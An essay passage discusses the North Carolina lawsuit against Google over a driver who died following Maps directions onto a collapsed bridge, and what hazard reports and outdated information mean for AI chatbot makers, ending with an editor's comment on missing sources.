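A North Carolina lawsuit raises the question of what a company owes its users once someone has told it about a hazard. In September 2022, a driver died when his car went off a collapsed bridge in Hickory. His family sued Google the following year. They allege that he was following directions from Google Maps, that the bridge had been down since 2013, and that people had reported it to Google, including a resident who used the app's own reporting tool in 2020. The suit also names companies that the family holds responsible for the bridge and the surrounding land.

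These are one side's allegations, and a barrier across the road could have prevented the death whatever the map showed. The hazard was also not changing fast. If the dates are right, the map was about nine years out of date, much longer than the time since a current model's training cutoff.

The family's argument depends more on the reports than on the age of the information. A company can argue that it had no reason to act if it had never heard of a bridge's collapse, but this is harder to argue if it received a report two years earlier and had a way to correct its map.

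It is less clear what would count as such a report for a chatbot, which has no shared map for the company to correct. Claude's users can send Anthropic feedback with a thumbs-down button, but a thumbs-down on "the bridge is open" could mean that the bridge has collapsed or that the user disliked the tone. A separate button for reporting a danger would make the meaning clear, and would also make it harder for the company to argue later that it did not know about the danger.

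Developers usually cannot correct a single fact inside a trained model, but they can correct known errors elsewhere in the product. Anthropic did so through its instructions to the model when it replaced the eating disorder helpline. A product that uses retrieval could block an outdated page or add a warning to it. Checking thousands of reports would be much harder, especially since some would be mistaken or malicious.

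A ruling about Google Maps would not settle these questions for assistants. A navigation app tells a driver where to turn while the car is moving, whereas an assistant usually answers hours or days before the trip and can state that it has not checked the road. That statement might help the company in court if it was specific and easy to notice. But if the company's published rules require the assistant to warn users about old information, and the assistant said a closed bridge was open without giving that warning, a claimant could argue that the company knew about the danger and had already described the precaution.

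<!-- For the editor: no page supplied for this section covers the Hickory lawsuit. Its details come from general knowledge and your brief and need a source, and its present status is missing. Also not covered by any page: OpenAI's usage terms, Google's statements on high-stakes searches, advice on AI from park agencies and foreign ministries, and a country-by-country check of which assistants take alert feeds. The Model Spec passages are from October 2025; compare them with the August 2026 text. -->
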